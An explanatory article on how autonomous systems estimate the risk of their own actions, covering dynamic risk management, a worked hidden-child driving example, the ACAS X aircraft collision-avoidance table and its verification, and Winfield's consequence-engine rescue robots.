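# On-board risk reasoning in AI systems and the problem of verifying it before deployment

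## What it means for a system to reason about its own risks

In on-board risk reasoning, a system estimates, while running, how much harm each of its possible actions might cause and uses the estimate to decide what to do. An aircraft's collision-avoidance computer does this when it compares climbing with descending. So does a program that predicts which files a command will delete before it lets another program run that command. Engineers have traditionally done this analysis themselves, before the system went into service. Handing part of it to the system makes sense where nobody can list in advance the situations it will meet. It also makes the system harder to verify, because somebody has to decide beforehand whether to trust it to assess risks in situations that no engineer has examined.

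The idea predates the current wave of AI. Wardziński (2008), in *Safety assurance strategies for autonomous vehicles*, compared two ways of making a driverless vehicle safe. Engineers can identify hazardous sequences of events and design barriers against them, or they can build a vehicle that assesses the risk of its possible actions as it drives and picks the safest one. Much of the engineering since then falls between the two.

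### The vocabulary

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines *risk*, as safety engineers use the word, as the severity of a harm multiplied by how often it occurs. A *hazard* is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. For example, fuel leaking near a hot engine is a hazard, and the fire is the harm. Dealing with one hazard often creates another. An engineer who adds a fire-suppression system must also consider what happens when that system fails. When a machine assesses a single action, it uses the probability of the harm instead of its frequency, and the result is a *risk estimate*.

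A machine needs a *world model* to predict what its actions will lead to. Bloomfield and Rushby divide this model into two parts. The *local model* represents what is there now. For a self-driving car, this includes the road layout, the signals, the positions of other road users and what they seem about to do. The *domain model* represents how such things change, including the effects of braking, tyre friction, momentum and human reaction time. Sensors and perception software keep rebuilding the local model as the car moves. The domain model is more stable, and engineers write it or train it from data. The *prediction horizon* is how far ahead the machine predicts using both models.

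*Rules* state what counts as harm or what the machine must not do. Ertle, Gamrad and colleagues, in *Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects*, give a household robot the rule that plastic near a heat source is dangerous. They accept that the rule has exceptions, because a robot that keeps all plastic away from heat errs on the safe side.

An *actor* is a component that proposes actions and carries them out, and a *guard* is one that checks a proposed action and can block or replace it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft that is flown by AI and allowed to fly only inside a marked block of airspace. The guard is a conventional navigation system that compares the aircraft's position with the boundary and takes over the guidance if the aircraft strays. A guard this simple needs no AI, which makes it much easier to verify.

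The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. A self-driving car's domain might include motorways but not city streets. Restricting the domain makes the safety problem smaller, but the car then needs a reliable way to detect that it has left the motorway.

*Verification* means showing that a system meets its stated requirements, and *validation* means showing that the requirements and models fit the real world. If a car is required to stay at least one metre from pedestrians, testing whether the software does so is verification, and asking whether a metre is enough when children dart sideways is validation. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that only verification can, in principle, be perfectly accurate. An *assurance case* (also called a safety case) brings the results together. The University of York's *Making the case for safety* (2020) describes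 it as a set of safety claims and evidence joined by an explicit argument. For the car, the top claim might be that it will not hit pedestrians, supported by the claim that it stays a metre away from them, with track tests as evidence. The argument has to explain why staying a metre away on the track is a reason to believe that the car will not hit pedestrians on the street.

### Four ways of managing risk during operation

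Limits fixed at design time require the least reasoning from the machine, because engineers make all the judgements about risk. They imagine a failure in each situation where it could occur, assess the risks, and build for the worst case. For example, they might cap a robot arm at a speed that would not injure somebody standing right beside it, and the cap would still apply at night in an empty hall. Most of the time, this caution serves no purpose. Weiss and Trapp (2019) argue in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* that for autonomous systems these worst-case assumptions become so strict that nobody could develop the systems at a reasonable cost.

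A monitor that watches a limit adds a small amount of machine involvement. An old example is the light barrier on an industrial press, which stops the press when a hand breaks the beam. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), published by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua in 2017, is a set of formulas for the minimum distance a car should keep. Mario Trapp's *Adaptive Safety Control* (Fraunhofer, 2023) puts RSS in the same class as the light barrier, though it is often described as dynamic, because its formulas contain constants. The same maximum braking rate, for example, has to serve for dry tarmac, heavy rain and snow. A monitor that looks up the braking rate for the present road surface removes some of the worst-case caution, but the machine must then recognise the surface, and engineers must still prove beforehand which rate is safe on which surface.

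Another limitation of monitors is that they typically give a qualitative signal, violated or not violated, with no probability of failure (*CUBICS*, 2026). A car one centimetre inside its limit produces the same signal as a car ten metres inside it.

At a higher level, the machine switches among modes that engineers have analysed in advance. Trapp's example is a driver-assistance system whose yaw-rate sensor, which measures how fast the car is turning, loses its calibration as the car drops into a cold, foggy valley. The system replaces the sensor with an estimator. The estimate is poorer, so the components that depend on it change their settings too. Trapp also describes a small driverless shuttle that has to get through crowds. Above 5 km/h, it stops whenever a pedestrian comes too close. In a dense crowd that would leave it permanently stuck, so from a standstill it follows a different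 safety concept, in which it monitors whether people are paying attention and edges forward into the gaps. Engineers assessed the risk of each mode, but the machine chooses which one to use. If it misclassifies the situation, it relies on a sound risk analysis that doesn't apply.

The same approach can work between products from different makers. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes a hay baler that takes over the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The baler's manufacturer cannot know which tractor a farmer will use, so each device carries a conditional safety certificate, reviewed by experts, that lists its guarantees and the conditions each one depends on. The devices evaluate these conditions in the field with simple yes-or-no logic. The baler might then set a maximum speed based on the result, so its design does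 not have to assume the worst tractor on the market.

In the most demanding approach, the machine analyses risk itself. Trapp, Schneider and Weiss (2018), in *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management*, proposed putting models of safety inside the running product, and Schneider and colleagues take a similar approach called dynamic risk management. This lets a machine keep operating with a fault that poses little danger in its current situation, when a worst-case design would have stopped it. The machine takes over assessing how dangerous the present situation is, which used to be the core of the engineer's job.

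Trapp doubts that any existing system reasons about its own risks. Instead, he writes, "we reason about risk and define rules that the system will follow." On his account, a car that computes collision probabilities is still running a monitor with a sophisticated metric, because engineers chose the formula and decided that a car obeying it would be safe enough. In 2023 he knew of no system that decided for itself whether a risk was acceptable, and he was glad of that.

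In on-board risk reasoning, people usually seem to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is too much, while the machine only works out the risk of a particular action in a particular place. The machine has to do this part because no engineer can know in advance whether a child is standing behind a particular parked van. The Fraunhofer essay acknowledges that the closer a system's own analysis comes to the level of risk, the less likely it is that anyone can assure its safety.

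Software that adapts itself while running is a large research field, but Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025) finds in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* that these systems rarely consider estimated risk when choosing between options. Most compare expected benefits, and some also consider the cost of making the change. One exception she describes is an approach that monitors how often obstacles occur, works out how badly they would affect the main goals, and changes countermeasures when those goals are at risk. Its designers evaluated it on ambulance dispatching.

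### The loop

Schneider and colleagues organise dynamic risk management around a loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and acting, with a store of models that all four stages share. The loop comes from earlier work on self-managing computers.

Monitoring collects readings about the surroundings and the machine's own health. Analysis then assesses the risk of the present situation and of the machine's planned actions. It also assesses the machine's capability, meaning what it can still do to prevent an accident or make one less severe, given the state of its brakes, its sensors and the weather. Planning looks for the behaviour that performs best while keeping the risk acceptable, and acting carries it out. In a car that uses RSS, for example, the plan might be to lengthen or shorten the distances that RSS enforces. The analysis models range from simple logical rules through Bayesian networks,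 which combine many conditional probabilities, to neural networks. Schneider and colleagues accept that some of these models may not reach the reliability that safety standards require. In that case, safety has to depend on a conventionally engineered last layer of defence.

For a single decision, the loop has six steps: perceive the surroundings, update the local model, predict the outcomes of each action, judge those outcomes by the rules, compare the result with a threshold, and act. An early design by Ertle and colleagues includes all six. They tested it on a simple arcade game in which an agent on a grid has to reach an exit without touching acid or a moving monster.

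1. The agent perceives its position, the type of field it is on and the points it has collected.
2. These readings form the current situation, which is its local model.
3. From a model of what each move does, it generates the future situations it could reach.
4. A single rule assigns a risk of 1, certain death, to any situation in which the agent shares a field with acid or the monster.
5. The agent is to avoid situations whose risk exceeds what is tolerable.
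6. It takes the route with the lowest total cost, where each move costs 1 plus the risk, in per cent, of the situation it leads to.

There is a refinement in how they calculate risk. A situation can be harmless in itself and still be one slip away from disaster. So they ask what would happen if the agent's next few moves were random. If one of three available moves is fatal, the risk at a margin of one move is 33%. If the agent would first have to make one particular choice out of three to get to that spot, the risk at a margin of two moves is 11%. For larger maps they put the chances of moving between situations into a matrix $M$ and the risks into a matrix $R$, and compute

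$$RP_n = M^n R^{T}$$

which gives the risk after $n$ random moves from every situation at once.

On a simplified level with 23 situations, the agent took a nine-move detour around the acid. Its highest risk on the way, measured as the chance of dying if its next two moves were random instead of planned, was 11.1%. Adding the monster and an emerald to collect raised the number of situations to 816. Fetching the emerald then took 42 actions, including waits for the monster to move away, and the highest risk rose to 37.5%.

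The loop can be computed, and it produces sensibly cautious behaviour, at least in a small grid world. Ertle and colleagues assumed that the representation of the surroundings was complete and that all the underlying processes were free of faults, and they said that neither assumption is trivial. A kitchen robot with the same planner would still have to recognise that the bowl is plastic and that the flat surface where it could put the bowl is a stove.

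### A worked example

The usual risk estimate for an action $a$ adds up, over all the outcomes $o$ that might follow, the probability of the outcome times its severity:

$$R(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, S(o)$$

Consider a car approaching a parked van. Its limit for any one action is a risk of 0.002. Hitting a child has severity 1, passing the van safely has severity 0, and for simplicity nothing else can happen. The local model gives a probability of 0.001 that a child is hidden behind the van. The domain model predicts that, if there is a child, driving on at the present speed will hit the child with probability 0.4. The estimate for driving on is

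$$0.001 \times 0.4 \times 1 = 0.0004$$

which is a fifth of the limit, and the car drives on.

Now suppose that 0.001 was the wrong number. There is a school across the road and it is mid-afternoon, and in scenes like this one a child is behind the van 20 times in a thousand. With the right probability, the risk was

$$0.02 \times 0.4 \times 1 = 0.008$$

or four times the limit. The car should have slowed down. Its prediction of the collision was correct, its rule was correct, it did the multiplication correctly, and it obeyed its threshold. The decision changes when the probability of a hidden child passes 0.005 (since 0.005 times 0.4 is exactly 0.002), so an estimate that was too low by a factor of twenty was more than enough to get it wrong.

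Even at the higher figure, the car would pass without incident 992 times in a thousand, so someone riding in it for a month would probably notice nothing. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a similar case, in which a car turns left across traffic and a pedestrian may be hidden from view. They argue that the most likely future, a clear crossing, should not determine whether the car accelerates. A world model trained and scored on predicting the likeliest future can score very well and still be poor at predicting the less likely but dangerous futures that the risk estimate depends on.

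### Where error enters

Errors can enter this calculation in five places: the local model, the domain model, the rules, the threshold, and the step from the estimate to the action. The cases in later sections differ considerably in which of these caused problems, and comparing them on that basis is more informative than judging the reasoning as a whole.

The error in the van example is in the local model, so improving the physics would not have helped. Even if the domain model had treated a collision with any hidden child as certain, the estimate would have been 0.001, still under the limit. Adding a guard that reads the same local model would not help either, because, as Bloomfield and Rushby stress, a check against a faulty model will approve a bad action. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for this condition, in which the machine is still running and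 still confident while acting on an invalid state. The problem is worse if the local model has no variable for what might be behind the van. Comparing predictions with outcomes can in principle correct a wrong probability, but Ma and colleagues point out that this calibration cannot recover a hazard that the model does not represent.

The figure of 0.4 comes from the domain model, and a wet road or worn brakes could make it too low. Physics is probably easier to predict than other people, who react differently depending on whether the car waits, creeps forward or accelerates. Driving records directly show only what followed the action a driver took, so predictions for the rejected actions rest on assumptions about how people would have responded. How far ahead the model predicts also matters. Ma and colleagues describe a slightly pushy merge that causes no collision but sets off a wave of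 braking further back. A model that stops predicting once the merge is complete will score it as harmless.

Rules fail mostly by leaving things out. If collision is the only harm listed, blocking a fire engine counts as zero risk. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents, reported by the City of San Francisco, in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. Ertle and colleagues imagine a service robot with no temperature sensor that follows its specification but rolls too close to a fireplace and burns. The severity weights are also part of the rules, and someone has to decide how many broken legs are as bad as one death. Ma and colleagues object to using a single score at all. Two actions can have the same score even if only one leaves room to brake when something goes wrong, and the sum in the formula above doesn't preserve that difference.

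The threshold of 0.002 was chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. As a real limit it would be far too high, because a car that always drove right at it would hit a child about once in every 500 such decisions. Any limit on single actions also fails to account for how risks accumulate. A car that passes a thousand vans at a risk of 0.0004 each, well under the limit every time, has about a one in three chance of hitting somebody (if the risks are independent). The threshold therefore has to depend on how often the machine will face the decision in deployment, which the formula does not include. Ertle and colleagues would also let a large enough benefit to the task offset some of the risk. People do this too, but it makes the effective threshold depend on how much the designers value finishing the task. Fraunhofer's position is that human engineers should continue to decide what risk is acceptable.

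Finally, a correct estimate has to lead to a suitable action in time. *Physical AI* (2026) separates three tasks: noticing that something is wrong, allowing or blocking a command, and finding something safe to do instead. The third is easy to underrate. If the car reaches the figure of 0.008 when it is already too close to stop, the figure is correct but too late to be useful, and if a lorry is following closely, braking hard carries its own risk. A robot that has to abandon a movement while carrying a full mug needs a surface within reach to put it on. Even an accurate estimate makes no difference if the component that chooses the action does not use it.

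## Aircraft collision avoidance: risk worked out before flight (ACAS X)

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) does most of its risk reasoning before flight. A computer works out what a pilot should do in each of millions of situations, and engineers load the results into the aircraft as a table. In flight, the system estimates which situation it is in and looks up what to do.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored ACAS X as the successor to TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which large airliners have carried since the 1990s. Both are the last layer of protection for when airspace design and air traffic control fail to keep two aircraft apart. TCAS extends the two flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft would pass too close, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to react, and picks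 the direction that gives more separation. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that gives enough separation. The pilots hear the result as a *resolution advisory*, such as "Climb, climb".

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that TCAS makes a mid-air collision about 8 times less likely if one of the two aircraft carries it, and about 62 times less likely if both carry it and both crews respond. The weakness of TCAS is that it relies on a single prediction. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS issued a climb advisory to one crew and a descend advisory to the other. The first crew instead followed a controller's instruction to descend, TCAS did not reverse the other crew's advisory, and the two aircraft collided. Engineers later modified TCAS to handle that situation, but Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos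 (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, argued that making it robust in general would take a fundamental redesign. Its logic was a large collection of if-then rules, and a small change to one rule could alter the collision risk in ways that were hard to predict.

### From a model of flight to a table

ACAS X models an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical description of a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes. The process has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each move between states after each action, and a penalty for each move. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the aircraft reached that state.

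For airliners, the state has five variables: the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the previous advisory, and the time left until they are close horizontally. The time variable represents all of their horizontal motion, which an instruction to climb or descend cannot change. Even with this simplification, the model may need 10 million states.

The transition probabilities are the system's domain model. They allow for random accelerations by the other aircraft (the *intruder*) and for varying delays before the pilot responds. An earlier version assumed that the pilot responded to every alert in the same way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warned that this assumption could make the system less safe when real pilots behaved differently, and extended the method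 to model pilot responses probabilistically.

The costs do the work of rules. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, has a very large cost. Issuing an advisory has a small one, and so do strengthening and reversing it. The expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

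where $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$, and the last term is the cost of doing the best thing from there on. *Dynamic programming* solves this equation backwards, starting from the moment of the possible collision, where the costs are known. Kochenderfer and colleagues needed about ten minutes on a desktop computer, and their table took up about 300 MB. The model contains more possible trajectories than there are particles in the universe, but the calculation never has to list them, because each time step needs only the results for the one after it.

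### A small example with invented numbers

Suppose time is divided into steps and altitude into blocks. If both aircraft are in the same block when no steps remain, they collide, which carries a penalty of 100. An advisory to climb or descend carries a penalty of 1 per step. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays in its block with probability 0.6 and drifts up or down by one block with probability 0.2 each. After a climb advisory, it rises one block with probability 0.8 and stays where it is with probability 0.2, because pilots are sometimes slow. A descend advisory works the same way in the other direction. To keep the example small, reversing an advisory carries no extra penalty.

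With one step left and both aircraft in the same block, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 100 = 60 for doing nothing and 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21 for climbing. The entry for that state is the lower value, 21. If the aircraft is one block above the intruder, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 100 = 20 for doing nothing and 1 for climbing.

Now go back one step. With two steps left and both aircraft in the same block, climbing leads to the entry of 1 with probability 0.8 and to the entry of 21 with probability 0.2:

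$$1 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 21 = 6$$

Doing nothing has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 21 + 0.4 × 1 = 13, so climbing is better. Repeating this calculation gives the following table.

| Blocks above the intruder | 1 step left | 2 steps left | 3 steps left | 4 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | climb or descend, 21 | climb or descend, 6 | climb or descend, 3.16 | no advisory, 2.46 |
| 1 | climb, 1 | climb, 1.2 | climb, 1.4 | no advisory, 1.54 |
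| 2 | no advisory, 0 | no advisory, 0.2 | no advisory, 0.36 | no advisory, 0.50 |

With four steps left, it is best to wait even if the aircraft are at the same altitude, because they may drift apart on their own and there is still time to act if they don't. The optimised logic for ACAS X also delays some alerts when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, until it is clearer which will end up higher. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, these delays surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

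People decide how much risk is acceptable by choosing the penalties for a collision and for an advisory, so the table has no separate risk threshold. If a collision is penalized 100 times as heavily as an advisory, an advisory in the last step is worth issuing only if it lowers the probability of a collision by more than one percentage point.

### What the system does in flight

Once a second, ACAS X takes new sensor readings and updates its *belief*, a probability for each state that the aircraft might be in. This is its local model. It then averages the table's costs over the belief and picks the action with the lowest result:

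$$Q(b,a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

In the example, suppose one step remains and the belief is 70% that the aircraft is one block above the intruder, 20% that it is level and 10% that it is one block below. Climbing then has an expected cost of 13, doing nothing 28 and descending 61, so the system tells the pilot to climb. If the belief were split evenly between one block above and one block below, climbing and descending would each have an expected cost of 41 and doing nothing 20. The system would issue no advisory, although an advisory would be right in either state. If the belief were 100% that the aircraft was one block above when it was really one block below, the system would choose to climb, at a true expected cost of 81.

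After the lookup, the system makes a few adjustments. Katz and colleagues explain that near the ground it adds penalties that discourage descending. When both aircraft have a collision-avoidance system, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "Do Not Climb", and the other adds a large penalty to every action that conflicts with the message. With several intruders, the system scores each action by its worst result against any one of them and chooses the action with the best score. If there is an intruder at the same distance on either side, the system may not turn at all. Checking the table alone doesn't cover these adjustments.

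### Simulated encounters and flight tests

To test the table on realistic encounters, engineers built a statistical *encounter model* from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One Bayesian network generates the starting positions and speeds of two aircraft, and a second generates how these change from moment to moment. The main measure of safety is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Because near misses are rare, engineers can generate more of the dangerous encounters and correct for this afterwards. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a computing centre in Massachusetts, reports a total of billions of virtual flight hours.

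Kochenderfer and colleagues also replayed radar recordings of over 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert, simulated particular procedures such as parallel landings, and reused a set of extreme encounters earlier used to stress-test TCAS. They reported that ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS. They gave the reduction in collision risk as 47% in one sentence and 54% in another. Their chart has risk ratios of 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X, a reduction of about 46%, so the 54% is probably the share of the risk that remained.

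The tests also exposed a problem. On approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, ACAS X issued 10,363 advisories, compared with 7,580 from TCAS. The engineers had left these approaches out of the model they used to compute the table because the approaches are dangerous only if somebody makes a mistake. They found the problem because their test encounters came from other sources, and they would probably have missed it if they had tested the table only against that model. The ACAS X family now has a variant, Xo, for operations of this kind.

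The developers spent 15 months tuning the logic, alternating between measuring its performance and adjusting it. For ACAS Xa, the airliner version, they also flew 279 scripted encounters. These let them check their simulators against real flights and find out what pilots thought of the alerts, but were far too few to estimate the rate of a rare event. A later nine-month evaluation on ordinary flights across the United States led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking software.

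### Searching for the likeliest failure

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most probable way a system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on prototypes of ACAS X during development, in encounters of two and three aircraft. A learning algorithm runs the simulator repeatedly. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the algorithm controls the simulation only indirectly, by choosing the seeds for the random numbers that determine sensor errors, aircraft movements and pilot responses. Its reward for each step is the logarithm of that step's probability, and a run that ends without a near mid-air collision incurs an infinite penalty. The highest-scoring run is therefore the most probable one that ends in a near mid-air collision.

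Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one near miss requires a pilot to ignore an advisory (probability 0.05) and the intruder to level off at the wrong moment (0.2). If these events are independent, their combined probability is 0.01, for a score of −4.6. A second near miss requires five separate sensor errors, each with a probability of 0.1, for a score of −11.5. The search would favour the first near miss, which engineers would also want to fix first.

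The method can find only failures that the simulator can produce. It does not estimate how often the system will fail overall, and an unsuccessful search does not prove that the system has no failures.

### Proving that advice is safe

A proof can cover every encounter within a range of conditions, including those that no simulation sampled. For example, two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude when one receives an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS assumes that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds and then accelerates downwards at a quarter of $g$. The aircraft reaches the required rate 3.1 seconds later, having dropped 39 feet, and needs another 2.4 seconds to be 100 feet below the intruder. The advice is therefore safe whenever the aircraft have at least 10.6 seconds before they are close horizontally, provided that the intruder stays level. If the pilot takes 8 seconds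 to react, however, the separation after 10.6 seconds is only 26 feet.

In 2015, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues did this for ACAS X much more generally in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. A *hybrid system* combines continuous motion, such as flight, with discrete events, such as a new advisory. They worked out the geometric configurations in which an advisory is safe under precise assumptions, and proved the result with theorem-proving software, which checks every step of the argument. They then compared these safe regions with the real system and found cases where its advisory conflicted with their theorem.

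Such a conflict would not necessarily have led to a collision, because the system might have corrected itself with a second advisory. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore extended the proofs to cover subsequent advisories. Their work was part of the ACAS X development programme, so they could report the conflicts to the people who were still changing the logic. A remaining weakness was that these analyses tightly restricted how the intruder could manoeuvre. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the two aircraft make independent decisions, which is closer to what happened over Überlingen.

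### Replacing the table with a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version for larger unmanned aircraft, also issues instructions to turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists seven state variables for this part of the logic, which has five possible outputs: clear of conflict, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Each additional variable multiplies the size of the table, so two more with ten values each make it a hundred times larger, which is a problem for a drone's computer. One way to shrink the table is to use binary decision diagrams, chains of yes-or-no tests that share repeated branches. Researchers have also trained neural networks to approximate the table, but a network can differ from it at points nobody has compared, so it needs its own checks.

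*Reluplex* (2017) presents a program for verifying neural networks and reports tests of it on a prototype of the ACAS Xu networks. Most of such a network is linear arithmetic, which is easy to analyse. Units that output $\max(0,x)$ make the analysis difficult because each can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$.

Reluplex searches for an input that breaks a stated property. Consider a toy network with one unit and output $d = 1 - 2\max(0, x-1)$, where $x$ is how far below the aircraft the intruder is, in hundreds of feet. A positive $d$ means the network ranks descending above climbing, and the property is that $d$ is never positive. For $x$ between 2 and 5, the unit is always on and $d = 3 - 2x$, which is at most −1, so the property holds. If the range starts at 1 instead, $x = 1.2$ gives $d = 0.6$, which is a counterexample.

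For larger networks, Reluplex avoids most of the on-or-off cases by letting a unit's input and output disagree temporarily and repairing them as it goes. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that it often doesn't need to split a unit into two cases. This let Reluplex handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) reports that its developers verified safety properties of an ACAS Xu network. These proofs cover only the properties that somebody thought to write down, and they don't show whether those properties are the right ones.

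### Which versions are in use in 2026

RTCA, the US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. Its current standard, DO-385A, covers the airliner version Xa and the special-operations version Xo. The FAA's approval order for equipment took effect in February 2020, but FAA official Maggard (2023) reported in the presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* that no manufacturer had applied for certification under it.

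US and European regulators have since acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*. It is less clear how many airliners carry it. The International Federation of Airworthiness says that Xa is already replacing TCAS as airlines renew their avionics. But a House Armed Services Committee summary of a 2026 bill still refers to "an anticipated certification deadline", so use of the system probably won't be widespread for some time.

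Maggard listed Xu, the small-drone version sXu and the rotorcraft version Xr at different stages of development. Unmanned Airspace reported that an FAA radar standard that took effect in February 2026 includes a class designed to support Xu. In 2026, US accident investigators at the NTSB were still asking RTCA to finalise and publish a standard for Xr.

### Why the checks were possible, and what they leave out

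Some design choices in ACAS X also made it easier to check. There are only five or seven variables, so a computer can cover the whole range of situations, and a theorem can describe the safe ones with a manageable set of formulas. The table does not change in flight, so engineers can test the same table that the aircraft will carry. Most encounters involve only two aircraft, which is the case the table describes.

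The results still depend on the encounter model. Airspace changes over time, and there may be too little data to build a model for new types of aircraft such as air taxis. Katz and colleagues accept that developers must rely on expert judgement in that case.

Sensors can also fail to detect an aircraft altogether. Maggard describes a 2006 collision over Brazil in which the crew of an Embraer jet did not realise that their transponder and TCAS were not operating. Neither they nor the crew of the oncoming Boeing 737 received an advisory, and a better table would not have changed that.

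International standards expect pilots to respond within five seconds. AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, an industry opinion piece, cites a study in which nearly half of pilots responded weakly or incorrectly. It doesn't name the study, so the figure deserves some caution, but even a much lower rate would matter for proofs that assume pilots respond promptly and correctly. The ACAS X model treats pilot response as probabilistic, which helps only to the extent that its probabilities are accurate.

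The January 2025 collision between a regional jet and an army helicopter over the Potomac in Washington, which killed 67 people, exposed a different problem. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* notes that the jet's TCAS worked as designed, but that it suppresses resolution advisories at low altitude. Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS programme, told investigators that ACAS Xa with its current altitude limits would not have issued one either. To get a resolution advisory from TCAS or Xa, he said, "you'd have to lower the inhibits". However accurate the costs in Xa's table are, they have no effect at altitudes where those limits block the advisory. In a simulation, a prototype of Xr on board the helicopter alerted its crew to the jet 73 seconds before the collision.

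## A robot that simulates the consequences of its actions

A *consequence engine* is a simulator that runs inside a robot and predicts how each of the robot's possible next actions would affect the robot and anyone nearby. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built one for small wheeled robots and tested whether it would let one robot keep others from harm. Unlike ACAS X, which uses a table, the robot computes its predictions while moving, twice a second.

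In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) recalls that until 2014 he thought no machine could choose its actions by ethical rules. He changed his mind after considering a simple case in which a bystander steps in when somebody is about to walk into a hole in the pavement. To do that, the bystander has to predict where the other person is heading. Engineers already had simulators that could make such predictions for a robot, which they routinely use to test control programs before running them on the real machine, and the new step was to put the simulator inside the robot.

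### One decision cycle

The robot's ordinary controller is the actor, and it can drive the robot without the engine, which runs alongside it as a guard. Every half second, the engine takes the current positions and headings of the robot and the others (its local model) and simulates the candidate actions one at a time. The simulator is the domain model. It contains some physics, an exact copy of the robot's controller, and the assumption that the others will keep moving in straight lines at their present speed.

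Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a human walking towards a hole and a robot that can take one of four actions. For each action, the engine scores the danger to the human and the danger to the robot separately, with 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
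| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | robot safe, human falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | robot safe, human falls in |

The engine then applies its rules. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, it outputs the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it outputs the least dangerous action or actions for the human. Here, only "ahead right" scores below 10 for the human, so the robot drives into her path. A robot that considered only its own safety would have turned left or stood still. The result resembles the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Winfield and colleagues don't claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

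Putting the human first can lead to a different choice from minimising the combined score. In his 2025 talk, Winfield also describes "ahead right" as the action with the lowest combined score, which is correct, as it scores 8 and the others score 10 or 20. But if the designers had rated a collision at 6, its combined score would have been 12, and a robot that minimised the total would have let the human fall in. A robot that put the human first would still have chosen "ahead right".

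That rule can endanger the robot, though. Suppose the human is walking safely past the hole, and the only danger to her is that the robot might turn right and hit her. Her scores are then 0, 0, 4 and 0. These are not all equal, so the engine outputs the three actions that score 0 for her, including "ahead", which sends the robot into the hole.

The robots in the experiments had more options than this. Their engine considered a grid of 30 points that the robot could drive to, and scored them with a formula that favoured getting closer to the goal, penalised the hole and, when somebody was in danger, gave even more weight to moving towards them. The simulator ran at about 600 times real speed, so it could simulate 300 seconds in each half-second cycle. That was enough to simulate each of the 30 actions once for 10 seconds. A single run gives one outcome and no probabilities, so the scores measure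 only severity. Simulating each action ten times would have given at least a rough probability, but would have left time for only three actions.

### Rescuing one robot, then two

The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm. One robot, called A after Asimov, had the consequence engine, and another, called H, stood in for a human. H could not detect the hole, but it could avoid obstacles with its infrared sensors, so A could turn it away from the hole by moving into its path. A camera system tracked the robots, and the engine ran on a laptop because A's own computer was not powerful enough. The experimenters had programmed the hole's position into the simulator, so A had an almost perfect local model, which a robot on a real pavement would not have.

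In the first trial, A was alone and always got around the hole. In the second, H headed for the hole, and A left its route, intercepted H and then carried on to its goal. This worked in every run, though the paper does not give the number of runs.

In the third trial, two robots headed for the hole from equal distances. A saved at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. Create Digital reports that A saved neither in 14 runs, so it saved exactly one in 16 and both in 3.

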